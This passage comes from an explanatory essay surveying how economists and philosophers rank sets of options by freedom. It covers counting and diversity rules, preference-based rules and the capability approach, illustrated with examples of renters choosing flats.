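Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, blames the no-choice axiom instead. He weakened the other two to see how much of the theorem would survive. If a second option only has to leave freedom no lower than before, two rankings are possible: counting, and a ranking in which all option sets offer equal freedom. Independence also has two halves, since it applies both to adding a shared option and to removing one. Foster doubts the half about removing. Without it, other rankings become possible, but they all count options up to some cap and ignore the rest. With a cap of six, for example, thirty flats offer exactly as much freedom as six. (If the two lists have five flats in common, removing those five leaves twenty-five flats against one, which no longer tie. That is how a cap violates the second half of independence.)

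These rankings all still depend only on the number of options, so Foster concludes that the theorem's result comes from the no-choice axiom. But he treats the half of the independence axiom about adding an option as beyond dispute, and the transport example needs only that half. Someone who thinks that a person with only a train and a person with only a blue car are equally unfree has to reject this half of the axiom.

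### Terrible options

Sen objects to the no-choice axiom. In a passage that Barberà and colleagues quote, he imagines being allowed to go home from the office only by hopping on one leg, or only by walking normally. He thinks it would be absurd to say that he has as much effective freedom in the first case as in the second. He objects similarly to the second-option axiom, since someone who can already walk home gains little from permission to hop.

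Van Hees holds that preferences matter to the value of freedom but aren't needed to measure how much of it there is. This is a reasonable defence of the no-choice axiom, because a man who can only walk home has no more choice than a man who can only hop, even though walking is more comfortable. The defence is harder to accept for larger sets, because under the cardinality rule someone who can get home in five painful ways is freer than someone who can walk or take the bus.

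One response is to weight each option and rank sets by total weight. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, suggests that this could reduce the influence of options that are unacceptable on human rights grounds. She compares a life with enough food and basic liberties to one of starvation and severe restrictions, and sees no reason to count them equally. Weighted counting satisfies the second-option axiom and independence, but it satisfies the no-choice axiom only if the weights are equal.

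Weights don't help with near-duplicates. If the train and the blue car have the same weight, adding the red car to each still produces a tie, because an option's weight doesn't depend on what else is in the set. And since every weight is positive, even a terrible option raises a set's total. Klemisch-Ahlert also shows that all weighted rules agree only when one set contains everything in the other. In every other comparison, the ranking depends on who chooses the weights.

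### Measuring how different the options are

Other economists kept the no-choice axiom but replaced independence with conditions based on how similar the options are. The resulting rules use only information about how the options differ, not anyone's preferences.

Klemisch-Ahlert herself proposes measuring the range of a set. She treats options as points in a space, such as flats plotted by rent and journey time. A rubber band stretched around the points would enclose an area called the convex hull, and a new option increases freedom only if it falls outside that area. A renter might be choosing among a flat at £900 a month with a 50-minute journey, one at £1,500 with a 10-minute journey and one at £1,400 with a 45-minute journey. A fourth flat at £1,250 with a 35-minute journey would fall inside the triangle these form, so by this measure it would add no freedom, even though it might be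 the compromise the renter wanted.

She uses the convex hull partly because someone who chooses repeatedly can reach the points in between on average, by alternating between extremes. That reason applies to repeated choices like lunch, but not to choosing a home. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, a set of survey slides, also complains that her axioms are less basic than one might like. One of them is that options inside the hull add nothing, which is most of what the rule was supposed to establish.

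Klemisch-Ahlert accepts that, when the rule is applied to free speech, allowing moderate opinions adds no freedom if people may already express the most extreme ones on a scale. Van Hees finds this odd and points out that a country that allows every opinion except those of the extreme right would also have less freedom of speech than one that allows only the two extremes. A rule proposed by another economist, Rosenbaum, has the same problem because it ranks sets of options by the distance between their two most different options.

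Klemisch-Ahlert also tried combining range with number. If number comes first and range only breaks ties, three cars of different colours beat a car and a train. If range comes first, two extreme opinions beat a hundred that stop just short of the extremes. If a set ranks higher only when it does at least as well on both, the rule can't compare two sets when one has more options and the other has a wider range.

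Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On diversity and freedom of choice*, proposed a rule that starts with a judgment of whether each pair of options is similar. The rule sorts the options into as few groups as possible, with all the options in each group similar to one another, and counts the groups. The two cars form one group, while the train and the red car form two, so the rule gives the right answer in the original example. Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, showed that this is the only rule that satisfies three conditions, one of which is the no-choice axiom. The rule therefore gives up independence but keeps the idea that a single option is no choice.

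This approach is weak because it treats any two options as either similar or not, with no degrees of similarity. Van Hees points out that a blue train and a red bus then offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine. A small change near the boundary can also affect the count too much. If flats count as similar when their rents are within £60 of each other, flats at £1,000 and £1,059 form one group, and raising the second rent by £2 doubles the count.

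### When similarity comes in degrees

Van Hees tried to replace the yes-or-no judgement with a distance between options. Under his version of independence, if two sets offer equal freedom, adding the same option to both adds more freedom to the set it is further from. If one set already offers more freedom, it stays ahead as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set. This seems to be what the transport example requires, but it needs a measure of how far an option is from a whole set. The obvious measure is the option's distance from the nearest member.

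That answer leads to a contradiction, even with four holidays in Greece that last one, two, three and four weeks (written 1, 2, 3 and 4). By the no-choice axiom, {1} ~ {4}. Adding the three-week holiday to both sets gives {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}, because its length differs by two weeks from 1 but by only one week from 4. The two-week holiday differs by one week from the nearest member of each of these sets, so adding it keeps the order the same and {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.

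The same two holidays can also be added in the opposite order. The two-week holiday is further from 4 than from 1, so {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}. The three-week holiday is one week from the nearest member of each, so {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}. This reverses the earlier ranking of these two sets, so no ranking can satisfy both conditions.

Using the furthest member instead leads to a similar contradiction, and so does a mixture of nearest and furthest under a somewhat stronger condition. These measures all ignore some members of the set. Adding up the distances to every member avoids the contradiction but brings back the problem of near-duplicates. Suppose a renter can choose between flats at the two ends of a 10-kilometre road. A flat halfway along is 5 kilometres from each, for a total of 10. A flat 100 metres beyond one end is 0.1 kilometres from the nearer flat and 10.1 from the other, for a total of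 10.2. By this measure it adds more freedom than the flat in the middle, even though it is almost next door to one the renter could already have. Van Hees shows that ruling out such cases, while still requiring more distant options to add more freedom, produces another contradiction.

He leaves open the possibility of measuring diversity. One alternative he mentions, developed by Nehring and Puppe, adds up the values of the attributes found in a set of options, counting each attribute only once. For example, suppose being a car and being a train are worth 5 each, and being blue and being red are worth 1 each. A blue car and a red car are then worth 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, because the second car adds only its colour, while the train and the red car are worth 5 + 5 + 1 = 11.

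Bervoets and Gravel doubt that anyone can justify exact numbers for how different two options are. They think biologists would agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon, but not that they differ exactly twice as much. Their rule needs only a ranking of pairs from most to least different, and it compares option sets by their most different pair. In their example, walking and taking the train are the most different of four ways to travel between two cities, so a choice between those two counts as no less diverse than a choice among walking, cycling, driving and taking the train. They admit that this is counterintuitive and suggest breaking ties by the second most different pair, then the third, and so on. The set of four would then rank above the set of two, but walking and the train would still rank above cycling, driving and the train, because the most different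 pair is still compared first.

Like simple counting, all these repairs to the cardinality rule satisfy monotonicity, so adding an option never reduces freedom. Some measures of diversity, however, can fall when an option is added. Bervoets and Gravel describe an index from biology based on Shannon's entropy, which is highest when a population is evenly divided among species. A list of three flats and three houseboats has an entropy of 1 bit. Adding 94 flats lowers it to about 0.19 bits. The renter can still choose any of the houseboats, so entropy is a poor measure of freedom, but it reflects how much less varied the list has become.

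### What counts as one option

To count options, we first have to decide what counts as a separate option. Suppose Ann can rent either of two flats and move in on any day in June, while Ben can choose among five flats but must move in on 1 June. If we count flats, Ben has five options and Ann has two. If we count combinations of flat and date, Ann has sixty and Ben still has five. Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to opposite conclusions about who has more freedom.

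The axioms can't settle this, because they apply only after someone has listed the options, and the same situation can rank differently depending on the list. If "car" is a single option, then under the no-choice axiom someone who has to drive is exactly as free as someone who has to take the train. But if the hire company has a blue car and a red one and the list records colour, the driver has two options and counts as freer.

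Dividing options more finely can increase the count almost without limit. A donor who can give any part of £2.50 to two charities and keep the rest has 21 options in steps of 50p and 31,626 in steps of a penny. If the amounts can vary continuously, the options are infinite, and Barberà and colleagues note that counting then provides no simple index. They report that Pattanaik and Xu also studied rankings of infinite sets, such as by volume, which in two dimensions means area. On a graph of the gift to one charity against the gift to the other, the donor's options fill a triangle. If the donor has to give away the whole £2.50, the options shrink to a line, which has no area. The donor can still split the money in any proportion but has no more freedom by this measure than someone with a single option.

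In machine learning, empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence which future states occur. In simple cases this amounts to counting the states the agent can reach, so some uses of empowerment have the same problem.

Grouping similar options makes the count less sensitive to fine divisions. If moving in on the 14th is treated as similar to moving in on the 15th, Ann's sixty options fall into far fewer groups. But somebody still has to judge whether a day's difference is small, and a difference that is trivial to most renters may be decisive for one whose current lease ends on the 14th. Deciding which differences matter seems to require considering what people might want from a flat, but these rules were designed to work without information about preferences.

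## Ranking sets of options by preferences

The cardinality rule and the diversity rules ignore what people want from their options. Sen argues that freedom can't be measured that way, since being free partly means being able to get things one values. In an example Foster adapts from Sen, one person has three options that are great, terrific and wonderful, while another has three that are bad, awful and dismal. Under the cardinality rule, the two people are equally free. The same may well be true under the diversity rules, because three awful options can differ from one another as much as three wonderful ones.

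Even if van Hees is right that preferences affect only the value of freedom and not its amount, anyone deciding which options to offer people will usually want to know the value.

Sen also thinks freedom depends on more than which options a person has. Foster imagines Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. She would have preferred civil engineering, but her society had closed it to her because it thought the job unsuitable for women. Sen distinguishes the process aspect of freedom, which is how a choice comes about, from the opportunity aspect, which is what the person can achieve by choosing. Rankings of option sets cover only the opportunity aspect. They can reflect the fact that Jill couldn't become an engineer, but they would rank her options the same way if the reason were that local firms had no vacancies.

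### Whose preferences count

A person's present preferences are the obvious ones to use and the easiest to find out, but preferences adapt to circumstances. If a prisoner learns to want nothing outside his cell, the cell becomes his best option. A ranking based on his present preferences may then rate him as free as people who can go anywhere, even though he has become more contented and hardly freer.

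A ranking could also include preferences the person may have in future. That helps if the prisoner might one day want to leave, but not if he is permanently resigned to staying.

A third approach is to use the preferences that a reasonable person could have in the same position. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed this in 1982, and Pattanaik and Xu developed it in *On Preference and Freedom* (1998). The prisoner's resignation no longer matters, because a reasonable person in his cell could want to get out. But it is hard to decide which preferences are reasonable, and Jones and Sugden take the answer as given. Puppe and Xu mention two alternatives: the preferences of everyone in the society, or the various points of view from which one person might judge her options. Researchers could observe the society's preferences more easily, but a whole society can adapt to its constraints, as a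 prisoner can.

### The best option on the list

We can compare the rules with a small example in which a renter wants quiet now but may later want town life. The flats' values here differ from those used earlier.

| Flat | Value if she wants quiet | Value if she wants town life |
|---|---|---|
| Canal | 8 | 2 |
| Garden | 6 | 5 |
| Station | 3 | 7 |
| Windowless cellar | 0 | 0 |

She could have any of four lists:

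- A: the canal flat
- B: the canal flat and the cellar
- C: the garden flat and the station flat
- D: the canal flat and the station flat

Given her present taste for quiet, the indirect utility of A, B and D is 8, and that of C is 6. Adding either the cellar or the station flat to the canal flat does not raise this value.

Foster derives the indirect utility ranking from axioms, much as Pattanaik and Xu derived the cardinality rule. He replaces the no-choice axiom with a requirement that lists of one flat rank in the same order as the flats themselves. He also requires that if a list is at least as good as each of two others, it is at least as good as those two combined. Counting violates this second requirement, because a list of three flats outranks each of two pairs with no flat in common, but not the four flats together. Indirect utility is the only ranking that satisfies both requirements,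 monotonicity, and the half of the independence axiom about adding an option.

Foster thinks anyone who values the other options needs to explain what they contribute. If we already know that the renter will take the canal flat, it is hard to see how also having the station flat as an option benefits her. One answer is that her future preferences may be uncertain.

### Two possible future tastes

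Kreps's preference for flexibility applies if the renter learns her taste only after choosing a list. If two tastes are equally likely, a list is worth the average of what she would get from it under each.

| List | Best value if she wants quiet | Best value if she wants town life | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |

C ranked last under indirect utility and now ranks second. The station flat adds 2.5 to the canal flat, while the cellar still adds nothing because she would never choose it.

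The station flat helps only if she learns her taste before signing for a flat. If she had to sign first, D would be worth 5, because the canal and station flats each average 5. The garden flat averages 5.5, so C would be the better list. More generally, Foster points out that the right ranking depends on whether people learn their preferences before choosing a list, after choosing a list but before choosing an option, or after choosing both.

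Kreps began with a person's ranking of option sets rather than a list of tastes. He assumed monotonicity, meaning that adding options never makes a set worse. He also assumed that if adding certain options to a set makes no difference, adding them still makes none after the set has grown. He proved that anyone whose complete and transitive ranking meets these conditions ranks sets as if she had several possible future tastes. How likely each taste is can't be inferred from the ranking, because a taste that is half as likely but matters twice as much contributes the same. Ryan contrasts this approach with Pattanaik and Xu's, which starts from a given collection of preferences.

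Kenneth Arrow proposed using the average as a measure of freedom. He argued that freedom has to be based on more than one possible preference, but a useful measure must also compare any two sets. He gave this interpretation mild support again in *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006).

Any such average depends on the probabilities. C is better than A only if the probability that she will want quiet is below five-sevenths, or about 71 percent. Foster avoids choosing a probability by ranking one list above another only if the first does at least as well under every taste and better under at least one. D then ranks above the other three lists and A ties with B, but neither A nor B can be compared with C. Foster calls this ranking effective freedom.

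He also finds that Arrow's average ranks sets exactly by size if a person's future preferences are equally likely to put the options in any order, and if an option's value is the number of options it beats or equals. Counting options is therefore the right way to measure flexibility when we know nothing about a person's tastes. But we know something about the tastes of almost any renter, for example that she won't want the cellar.

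### Combining the best option with the number of options

Some economists want to value a set of options by how many it contains as well as by how good the best one is. In *Ranking opportunity sets* (1994), Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied four ways of combining the two, all based on the person's present preferences.

If we compare the lists' best options first and use the number of options only to break ties, B and D tie at the top, followed by A and then C. If we compare number first, B and D still tie at the top, but C moves ahead of A. A dominance rule ranks one list above another only when it does at least as well on both criteria and better on one, so it doesn't rank A, which has the better flat, against C, which has more flats. The fourth rule, leximax, compares the best options, then the second-best and so on, and a list that runs out of options first ranks lower. This gives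 the order D, B, A, C.

Another approach is to combine quality and number in a single score, but this can reverse the ranking of two sets when both gain the same option. In an example from Foster, one set has three options and a best value of 7, and another has four options and a best value of 5. Averaging the two figures gives scores of 5 and 4.5. If both sets gain a new option worth 8, their scores become 6 and 6.5, so the second set now ranks higher.

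All four of the 1994 rules rank B above A, so adding a windowless cellar counts as an improvement. Pattanaik and Xu themselves later rejected this kind of conclusion. Potoms and Lauwers quote them discussing an example Sen had used, in which a person gains the option of being beheaded at dawn. Pattanaik and Xu wrote that even people who value freedom for its own sake would normally agree that this option doesn't increase the person's freedom. Potoms and Lauwers point out that the four earlier rules count it as an increase.

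Potoms and Lauwers's own rule first compares the best option in each set. If those are equally good, the set with more options as good as its best ranks higher. If someone has twelve equally good options, adding beheading doesn't change the set's rank, but removing one of the twelve lowers it. No two flats in the renter's example tie, so the rule gives the same order as indirect utility. Potoms and Lauwers expect ties to be common in real life, because people with many options may regard several as almost equally good. But the rule counts only exact ties, so adding a flat worth 7.99 to a list with the canal flat would raise the list's rank no more than adding the cellar would.

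### Essential options

In 1996 Clemens Puppe called an option essential to a set if removing it would leave the person with less freedom, and he required every set to have at least one essential option. Indirect utility can fail even this weak requirement. If two flats tie for best, removing any one flat leaves the best remaining flat just as good, so no flat is essential. Under the cardinality rule, every option is essential.

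The definition doesn't specify which options are essential. Puppe and Xu suggest treating an option as essential if it is best under at least one of several relevant preferences. To compare two sets, they find the essential options in the combined set and see which of the original sets has more of them. For example, C and D together contain the canal, garden and station flats. The canal flat is best for someone who wants quiet, and the station flat is best for someone who wants town life. D has both essential flats and C has only the station flat, so D ranks higher. A, B and C all tie below D.

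The rule also avoids Sen's objection to the no-choice axiom. It requires two one-flat lists to tie only if each flat would be essential in a list containing both. A list with only the canal flat therefore ties with a list with only the station flat, but not with a list with only the cellar, because nobody would choose the cellar if the canal flat were available.

However, Puppe and Xu show that the rule's rankings can form a cycle. Suppose a building by the canal has one large flat and three small ones. People disagree about which small flat is best, but everyone prefers the large one to any of them. Two other flats, in different parts of town, would each be some people's first choice even if the large flat were available.

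- The three small flats beat the two flats elsewhere by three essential options to two.
- The two flats elsewhere beat the large flat by two to one.
- The large flat beats the three small flats by one to none.

Puppe and Xu prove that the rule is transitive only if there is a single ordering whose top-ranked options in each set are that set's essential options. A rule meant to account for several preferences therefore ranks sets consistently only when one ordering can replace those preferences, and that ordering might not be anyone's actual preference.

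### Counting what reasonable people would choose

Pattanaik and Xu's simplest rule of this kind counts the options on a list that at least one reasonable person would choose from it. If wanting quiet and wanting town life are both reasonable, D has two such options and A has one. B also has one, because no reasonable person would choose the cellar. C has two, because someone who wants quiet would choose the garden flat and someone who wants town life would choose the station flat.

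The rule handles the cellar correctly, but it ranks lists C and D equally, even though D is better for someone who wants quiet and just as good for someone who wants town life. It counts the garden flat on C as much as the canal flat on D because each is someone's first choice from its list.

Adding a better option can even lower the count. Suppose list D gains a penthouse that every reasonable person would rank first. Nobody would now choose the canal or station flat, so the count falls from two to one. The list has improved for everyone, but it offers less freedom by this measure. The simple count therefore violates monotonicity.

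Romero-Medina (1998), in *More on Preference and Freedom*, objects to measuring freedom by counting the options that some reasonable person might prefer to the rest. In the paper's example, a condemned prisoner can choose beheading, hanging or the electric chair, and some reasonable person might prefer each, so the count is three. If life in prison becomes available and every reasonable person prefers it, the count falls to one. By this measure, someone choosing among three ways to die could have more freedom than someone choosing between life and death.

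The simple count does not satisfy monotonicity, although Arlegi and Dimitrov (2005) write in *On freedom, lack of information and the preference for easy choices* that all the rules in this literature do.

Pattanaik and Xu also proposed an adjusted count, which Puppe and Xu describe. When comparing two lists, it leaves out any option that no reasonable person would choose if it were added to the other list. When D is compared with the same list without the penthouse, the canal and station flats no longer count on the shorter list, because nobody would choose them over the penthouse. The longer list now ranks higher, with one option counted against none. The adjusted count also ranks D above C, because nobody would choose the garden flat if it were added to D. Adding an option can never lower a list's rank, because an option on the shorter list counts only if somebody would still choose it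 from the longer list, and then it counts there too.

Romero-Medina instead counts only the options that some reasonable person would choose if everything conceivable were available. The three methods of execution then score zero, and adding life in prison raises the score to one. But this makes people's freedom depend on options nobody has. If every reasonable child wants the same toy for Christmas, a shop that stocks every other toy offers no more freedom than an empty shop. Romero-Medina considers such cases pathological, because reasonable preferences should normally be more varied. He also suggests breaking ties by removing everyone's first choices and comparing the sets again. This could distinguish between selections of censored newspapers in a country without a free press.

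One could also accept that the penthouse lowers the count because, like Sugden's perfect fourth option, it leaves less need for judgement. The simple count could measure how much there is to decide rather than how much the person can get. That measure is coherent, but a lower count would then be a poor reason to withhold the penthouse.

### Three conditions that clash

Jones and Sugden proved that some attractive ideas about freedom and preference can't be combined. They called an option in a set significant if some reasonable person would strictly prefer it to all the others. They then considered three conditions.

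| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No choice | Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom |
| Significant additions | Adding an option that is significant in the enlarged set increases freedom |
| Insignificant additions | Adding an option that is not significant in the enlarged set leaves freedom unchanged |

No transitive ranking can satisfy all three conditions if there is even one pair of options, such as the canal flat and the cellar, that every reasonable person ranks the same way. Adding the canal flat to the cellar is a significant addition, so {canal, cellar} ≻ {cellar}. By the no-choice condition, {cellar} ~ {canal}. Adding the cellar to the canal flat is an insignificant addition, so {canal} ~ {canal, cellar}. Transitivity would then require the pair to offer more freedom than itself, which is impossible.

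Each ranking must violate at least one of the conditions. The cardinality rule violates the condition on insignificant additions because it counts the cellar. Foster's effective freedom violates the no-choice condition because it ranks the canal flat above the cellar. The simple count of reasonable people's choices violates the condition on significant additions because adding the canal flat to the cellar leaves the count at one.

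Which condition to drop depends on the purpose of the ranking. If the ranking is meant to measure what people can achieve, Sen's objection seems a decisive reason to drop the no-choice condition. If it is meant to measure how much a person gets to decide, the condition on significant additions should go, because a single option leaves nothing to decide, however good it is.

### How the rules compare

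In the table below, a worthless option is one everyone ranks last, such as the cellar. A near-duplicate is a second canal flat that differs only in its red front door, which some people slightly prefer. Lists joined by an equals sign are tied.

| Rule | Order of the renter's lists | Does a worthless option count? | Does a near-duplicate count? | Can an addition lower the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
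| Cardinality rule | B = C = D > A | Yes | Yes, as a full option | No |
| Indirect utility | A = B = D > C | No | Only if she prefers it | No |
| Flexibility, with equally likely tastes | D > C > A = B | No | Slightly, if she might prefer it | No |
| Best option first, then number | B = D > A > C | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number first, then best option | B = D > C > A | Yes | Yes, as a full option | No |
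| Dominance on both | B = D above A and C, which it can't compare | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leximax | D > B > A > C | Yes | Yes | No |
| Best option, then number of ties | A = B = D > C | No | Only if it is at least as good as the best | No |
| Essential options | D > A = B = C | No | Yes, if best under some preference | No, but rankings can be circular |
| Simple count of reasonable choices | C = D > A = B | No | Yes, if some reasonable person would choose it | Yes |
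| Adjusted count of reasonable choices | D > C > A = B | No | Yes, unless the other list makes it irrelevant | No |
| Romero-Medina's count | D > A = B = C | No | Yes, if it is someone's first choice from everything | No |

Taking preferences into account handles worthless options better than near-duplicates. If some reasonable people prefer a red car to a blue one and others prefer the blue, both cars count in full, just as a car and a train would. The flexibility rule handles near-duplicates better because it considers how much an option adds. Suppose the red door makes the second canal flat worth 8.1 to someone who wants quiet but changes nothing for someone who wants town life. Adding that flat raises the average by only 0.05, while adding the station flat raises it by 2.5. But the flexibility rule requires figures for how much people value each option, while most of the other rules require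 only how people rank them.

### Why monotone rankings miss Dworkin's harms

In the cases Dworkin described, a person gains an option, keeps the others and ends up worse off. Monotonicity requires a ranking to place the larger set at least as high as the smaller one even in these cases, however great the harm.

That may be correct if the ranking measures only freedom, because a night cashier who can open the safe may be freer than one who can't, even though she may also be in more danger. Foster assumes that the added options have positive value and that the extra burden of deciding does not outweigh the benefits, which excludes many of the cases that interested Dworkin.

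Describing the options more fully can reveal some of the harms. For instance, when Velleman's dinner invitation arrives, staying at home comes to mean refusing it, and indirect utility falls from 5 to 4. But it falls only because someone has already worked out the harm of refusing and included it in the values. The cardinality rule still ranks the situation after the invitation higher, because it has two options instead of one.

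Giving up monotonicity isn't enough to identify when added options harm people. The simple count of reasonable choices falls when the penthouse is added, even though adding it harms nobody. The temptation model can capture a real harm, but it needs a separate measure of how tempting each option is.

Potoms and Lauwers (2013), in *Ranking opportunity sets, averaging versus preference for freedom*, drop monotonicity, citing temptation, the cost of thinking and limited attention. They require a pair of unequal options to rank below the better one alone and above the worse one alone. Under the resulting rules, A ranks above both B and D, because every inferior option counts against a list. But the rules depend only on the number of inferior options, so the station flat counts against a list as much as the cellar does. It also makes no difference whether the renter can reject an option at a glance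 or has to spend an afternoon viewing it.

Arlegi and Dimitrov take account of what the chooser knows. One of their rules subtracts the number of unfamiliar options from the number of familiar ones. A list of six flats a renter knows well and eighteen she knows nothing about scores −12, while a list of one familiar flat scores 1. Another rule gives priority to avoiding unfamiliar options, so it ranks having no flats above having thirty familiar flats and one unfamiliar one. These penalties are hard to accept, but the approach does account for how telling the renter about the eighteen flats could help her without changing the list.

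Even a ranking that includes what the chooser knows leaves out what other people believe. If a sign convinces robbers that the cashier can't open the safe, she is in less danger, but the sign doesn't change her options, her preferences or her knowledge of the safe. A ranking based only on those things would rate her situation the same with or without the sign.

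## When an added option is an added capability

A letting agent can add a thirty-first flat to a renter's list in a minute, but the addition may not let her live in any way she couldn't before. The rules for ranking option sets don't account for this, because they assume she could have any flat on the list. Whether her capability has grown depends on her circumstances as well as the list.

Sen uses "capability" to mean the set of alternative lives open to a person (Gasper and van Staveren, *Development as Freedom – and as What Else?*, 2003). Each of these lives combines several functionings, so a person's capability depends on which functionings she can have together. Schmidt compares Clara, who can have either a family or a career, with Sylvia, who can have either or both. Similarly, if a renter can already live near her work or near her elderly father, a flat close to both would add a way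 of life that none of her other options allowed.

### From a listing to a home

The renter can't take the flat unless she knows about it. Schmidt imagines Amazon's American site, with its roughly 75 million products, without categories, so that customers had to click through the items one by one. Every product would still be for sale, but he thinks customers would clearly have much less freedom of choice because finding anything would take so long.

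She also has to understand what she is being offered. If she doesn't realise that the lease makes her pay for roof repairs, she believes she can have a cheap flat when she can only have an expensive one.

Then she needs the means and skill to use the option, and people differ in how much they need. Sen points out that someone with a larger body or a faster metabolism needs more food, and so more income, to be as well nourished as other people. Commitments to others can matter as much as money. Gasper and van Staveren describe a woman who is legally allowed to take part in some public activity but has young, old or infirm relatives to care for. Whether we call her free to take part depends on how important we think the activity is, and on whether we see her caring only as a fulfilling choice or also as a burden. A renter who cooks for her father every evening is in a similar position when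 a flat becomes available across the city.

Finally, the flat has to lead to something she has "reason to value", in Sen's phrase, which is the hardest condition to apply. Gasper and van Staveren observe that not all freedoms are good, and that Sen has still resisted making an explicit list of the capabilities that matter. His phrase excludes a flat that differs from another only in its door number, but doesn't settle whether a renter has reason to value living above a casino.

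These conditions can rule out most of a list. Suppose the renter needs step-free access, which only twelve of thirty flats have, and she can afford the deposit on only four of those. Adding a thirty-first flat with stairs would still leave her with four flats she could rent. A loan for the deposit would raise that number to twelve without adding any flats to the list.

Countries can show the same gap between what people could buy and what they can do. Sen compares South Africa, where income per head in 1984 was $2,340, with Sri Lanka, where it was $360. Life expectancy was 54 in South Africa and 70 in Sri Lanka. He grants that a long life is an achievement rather than a freedom, but treats it as a good guide to freedom because nearly everyone takes the chance to live longer. Average income doesn't show how income is distributed, so part of the gap probably reflects South Africa's extreme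 inequality. Sen attributes much of Sri Lanka's success to public services. Its government introduced free or subsidised food in 1942 and greatly expanded health care, and the death rate fell from 20.6 to 12.6 per thousand between 1940 and 1950.

### Options that change what a person is doing

An option can add to someone's capability even if she never takes it. In Sen's example, someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the one fasting could have eaten. If her food disappears, she can no longer fast, even though she wasn't going to eat it.

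Sen writes x/S for choosing x from the set S. If S shrinks to T and the person still chooses x, she now has x/T, which may be worth less to her. Sen imagines preferring *The Times* to other newspapers until the government forbids him to read any other, when he might pick up a different paper or none. He would then be breaking a standard principle of rational choice, which requires that someone who picks x from a set also picks it from any subset that contains x, but he wouldn't be confused about what he wants.

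The same notation fits Velleman's dinner invitation, which made an evening at home worse. Adding an option to T turns x/T into x/S, and this can raise or lower the value of x. Sen's examples therefore give no general reason to expect an added option to help, but they do show that nobody can judge one only by whether the person takes it.

### The capability to live undisturbed

In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen considers whether more freedom can disadvantage the person who has it. More options can bring more decisions, and someone who has to keep making decisions may lose the capability to live an undisturbed life. On this view, the burden of the extra decisions is partly a loss of freedom, because the person loses one capability while gaining others.

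Suppose a tenant's rent has always included heating and broadband, and her landlord then requires each tenant to choose suppliers every January. She can keep the same suppliers or pick others, but she can no longer live there without thinking about suppliers. Neither set of possible lives contains the other, so monotonicity doesn't apply.

Sen's point applies more directly to added decisions than to added options. A thirty-first flat doesn't give the renter another decision, though it may prolong the one she already faces. If she can ignore the extra flat without any burden, she can live as undisturbed as before.

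Sen's treatment accepts Dworkin's claim, which was only that more choice is not always desirable. But it does answer someone who dismisses Dworkin's cases because they concern welfare and freedom matters more. If the night cashier who learns to open the safe can no longer work a shift without risking a robbery, she has lost something she was able to do, and even someone who cared only about capability would have to take that loss into account.

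In another way, though, Sen redescribes the problem. Almost any harm can be described as the loss of a capability to live without it, such as the capability to live without regret or temptation. If we allow this, the claim that more capability is always better becomes very hard to refute, but it also tells us very little about whether to add an option. We still have to decide whether choosing one's own broadband is worth an annual chore. Sen's account lets us compare the drawbacks of choice that Dworkin describes with its benefits in the same terms, but as Sen said in his 1987 lecture, we can't avoid judging how much different capabilities matter.

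### Raz's adequate range and Wall's objections

If adding options can make people worse off, perhaps they need only enough options. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that living autonomously requires an adequate range of options. Wall discusses Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food and water to survive. The man still has choices, possibly many by the cardinality rule, but they are all too trivial for him to lead his life on his own terms.

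According to Raz, an adequate range of options should let a person exercise, over a lifetime, all the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, stimulating the senses, and engaging the imagination and affections. It should also let her leave any of them undeveloped.

Wall thinks this test is too easy to pass. An Old Order Amish community offers its members ways to move, imagine, love and think, but he doubts that this gives them an adequate range of options for autonomy. He allows that a longer list of drives might fix this. The test also leaves out people's need for options that suit their own natures, because it concerns drives that everyone shares.

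Another proposal is to guarantee everyone a variety of options in the areas of life that matter most, such as work, relationships, politics and expression. Wall replies with the example of a man who has organised his life around family farming. If competition drives small farms out of business, he may have many other occupations to choose from and still be unable to live the life he has chosen. Wall calls the options a person needs for that life "vital". Which options are vital depends on what the person has already committed to, so two people with the same options can be in very different positions.

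The case for adding options is complicated because the market that ruins the farmer may also give shoppers cheaper food and young people new careers. Wall concludes that an environment that supports autonomy must welcome new ways of living while preserving some old ones, and that there may be no set of options that is adequate for every member of a modern society.

Wall's more basic objection is that an adequate range of options can still be improved. Suppose Henry already has an adequate range, and someone could offer him another option that would engage his interest without leading him astray or distorting his decisions. Anyone who cares about Henry's autonomy has a reason to offer it. Wall therefore asks which set of options would be best for a person, which need not be the largest or most varied. People need options that are worthwhile and that they find worthwhile. Once they have plenty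 of good ones, adding worthless ones doesn't improve the set.

Raz's defenders could say that Henry's extra option makes his life more pleasant but no more autonomous. Wall concedes that if autonomy stops benefiting people beyond some point, they have no autonomy-based interest in options that would take them past it. The example of Henry refutes the idea that an adequate set of options always leaves nothing to gain, but it doesn't show how much people with good sets of options usually stand to gain from more.

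Wall also distinguishes an interest in an option from a claim to it. Keeping the family farm going might cost other people too much, so the farmer may have no claim to their help. Wall objects to societies that refuse to pay and then reassure themselves that the farmer has adequate options anyway.

### Schmidt's case for more choice

Schmidt opposes what he calls the Sufficiency View, the claim that expanding choice is an important social goal only until people have about as much choice as well-off people in rich liberal countries have now. In its strong form, societies above that level have a reason to reduce choice. In its weakest form, they may have a slight reason to keep expanding it, but not by sacrificing other goods. To refute the weakest form, Schmidt has to show that further gains are substantial, which is harder than showing that they exist.

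His positive argument begins with reasons to want options before knowing which will be useful. People change more than they tend to expect. They also learn from seeing how others live, so one person can benefit from choices that only her neighbours make. None of these reasons clearly stops applying at today's level of choice.

They apply to autonomy as well as welfare. Schmidt imagines a woman with a passion for dancing who wins the lottery. Her desires were already her own, and the money doesn't make them more so. But she no longer needs a wage, so she can spend her life dancing, and in that sense she lives more autonomously.

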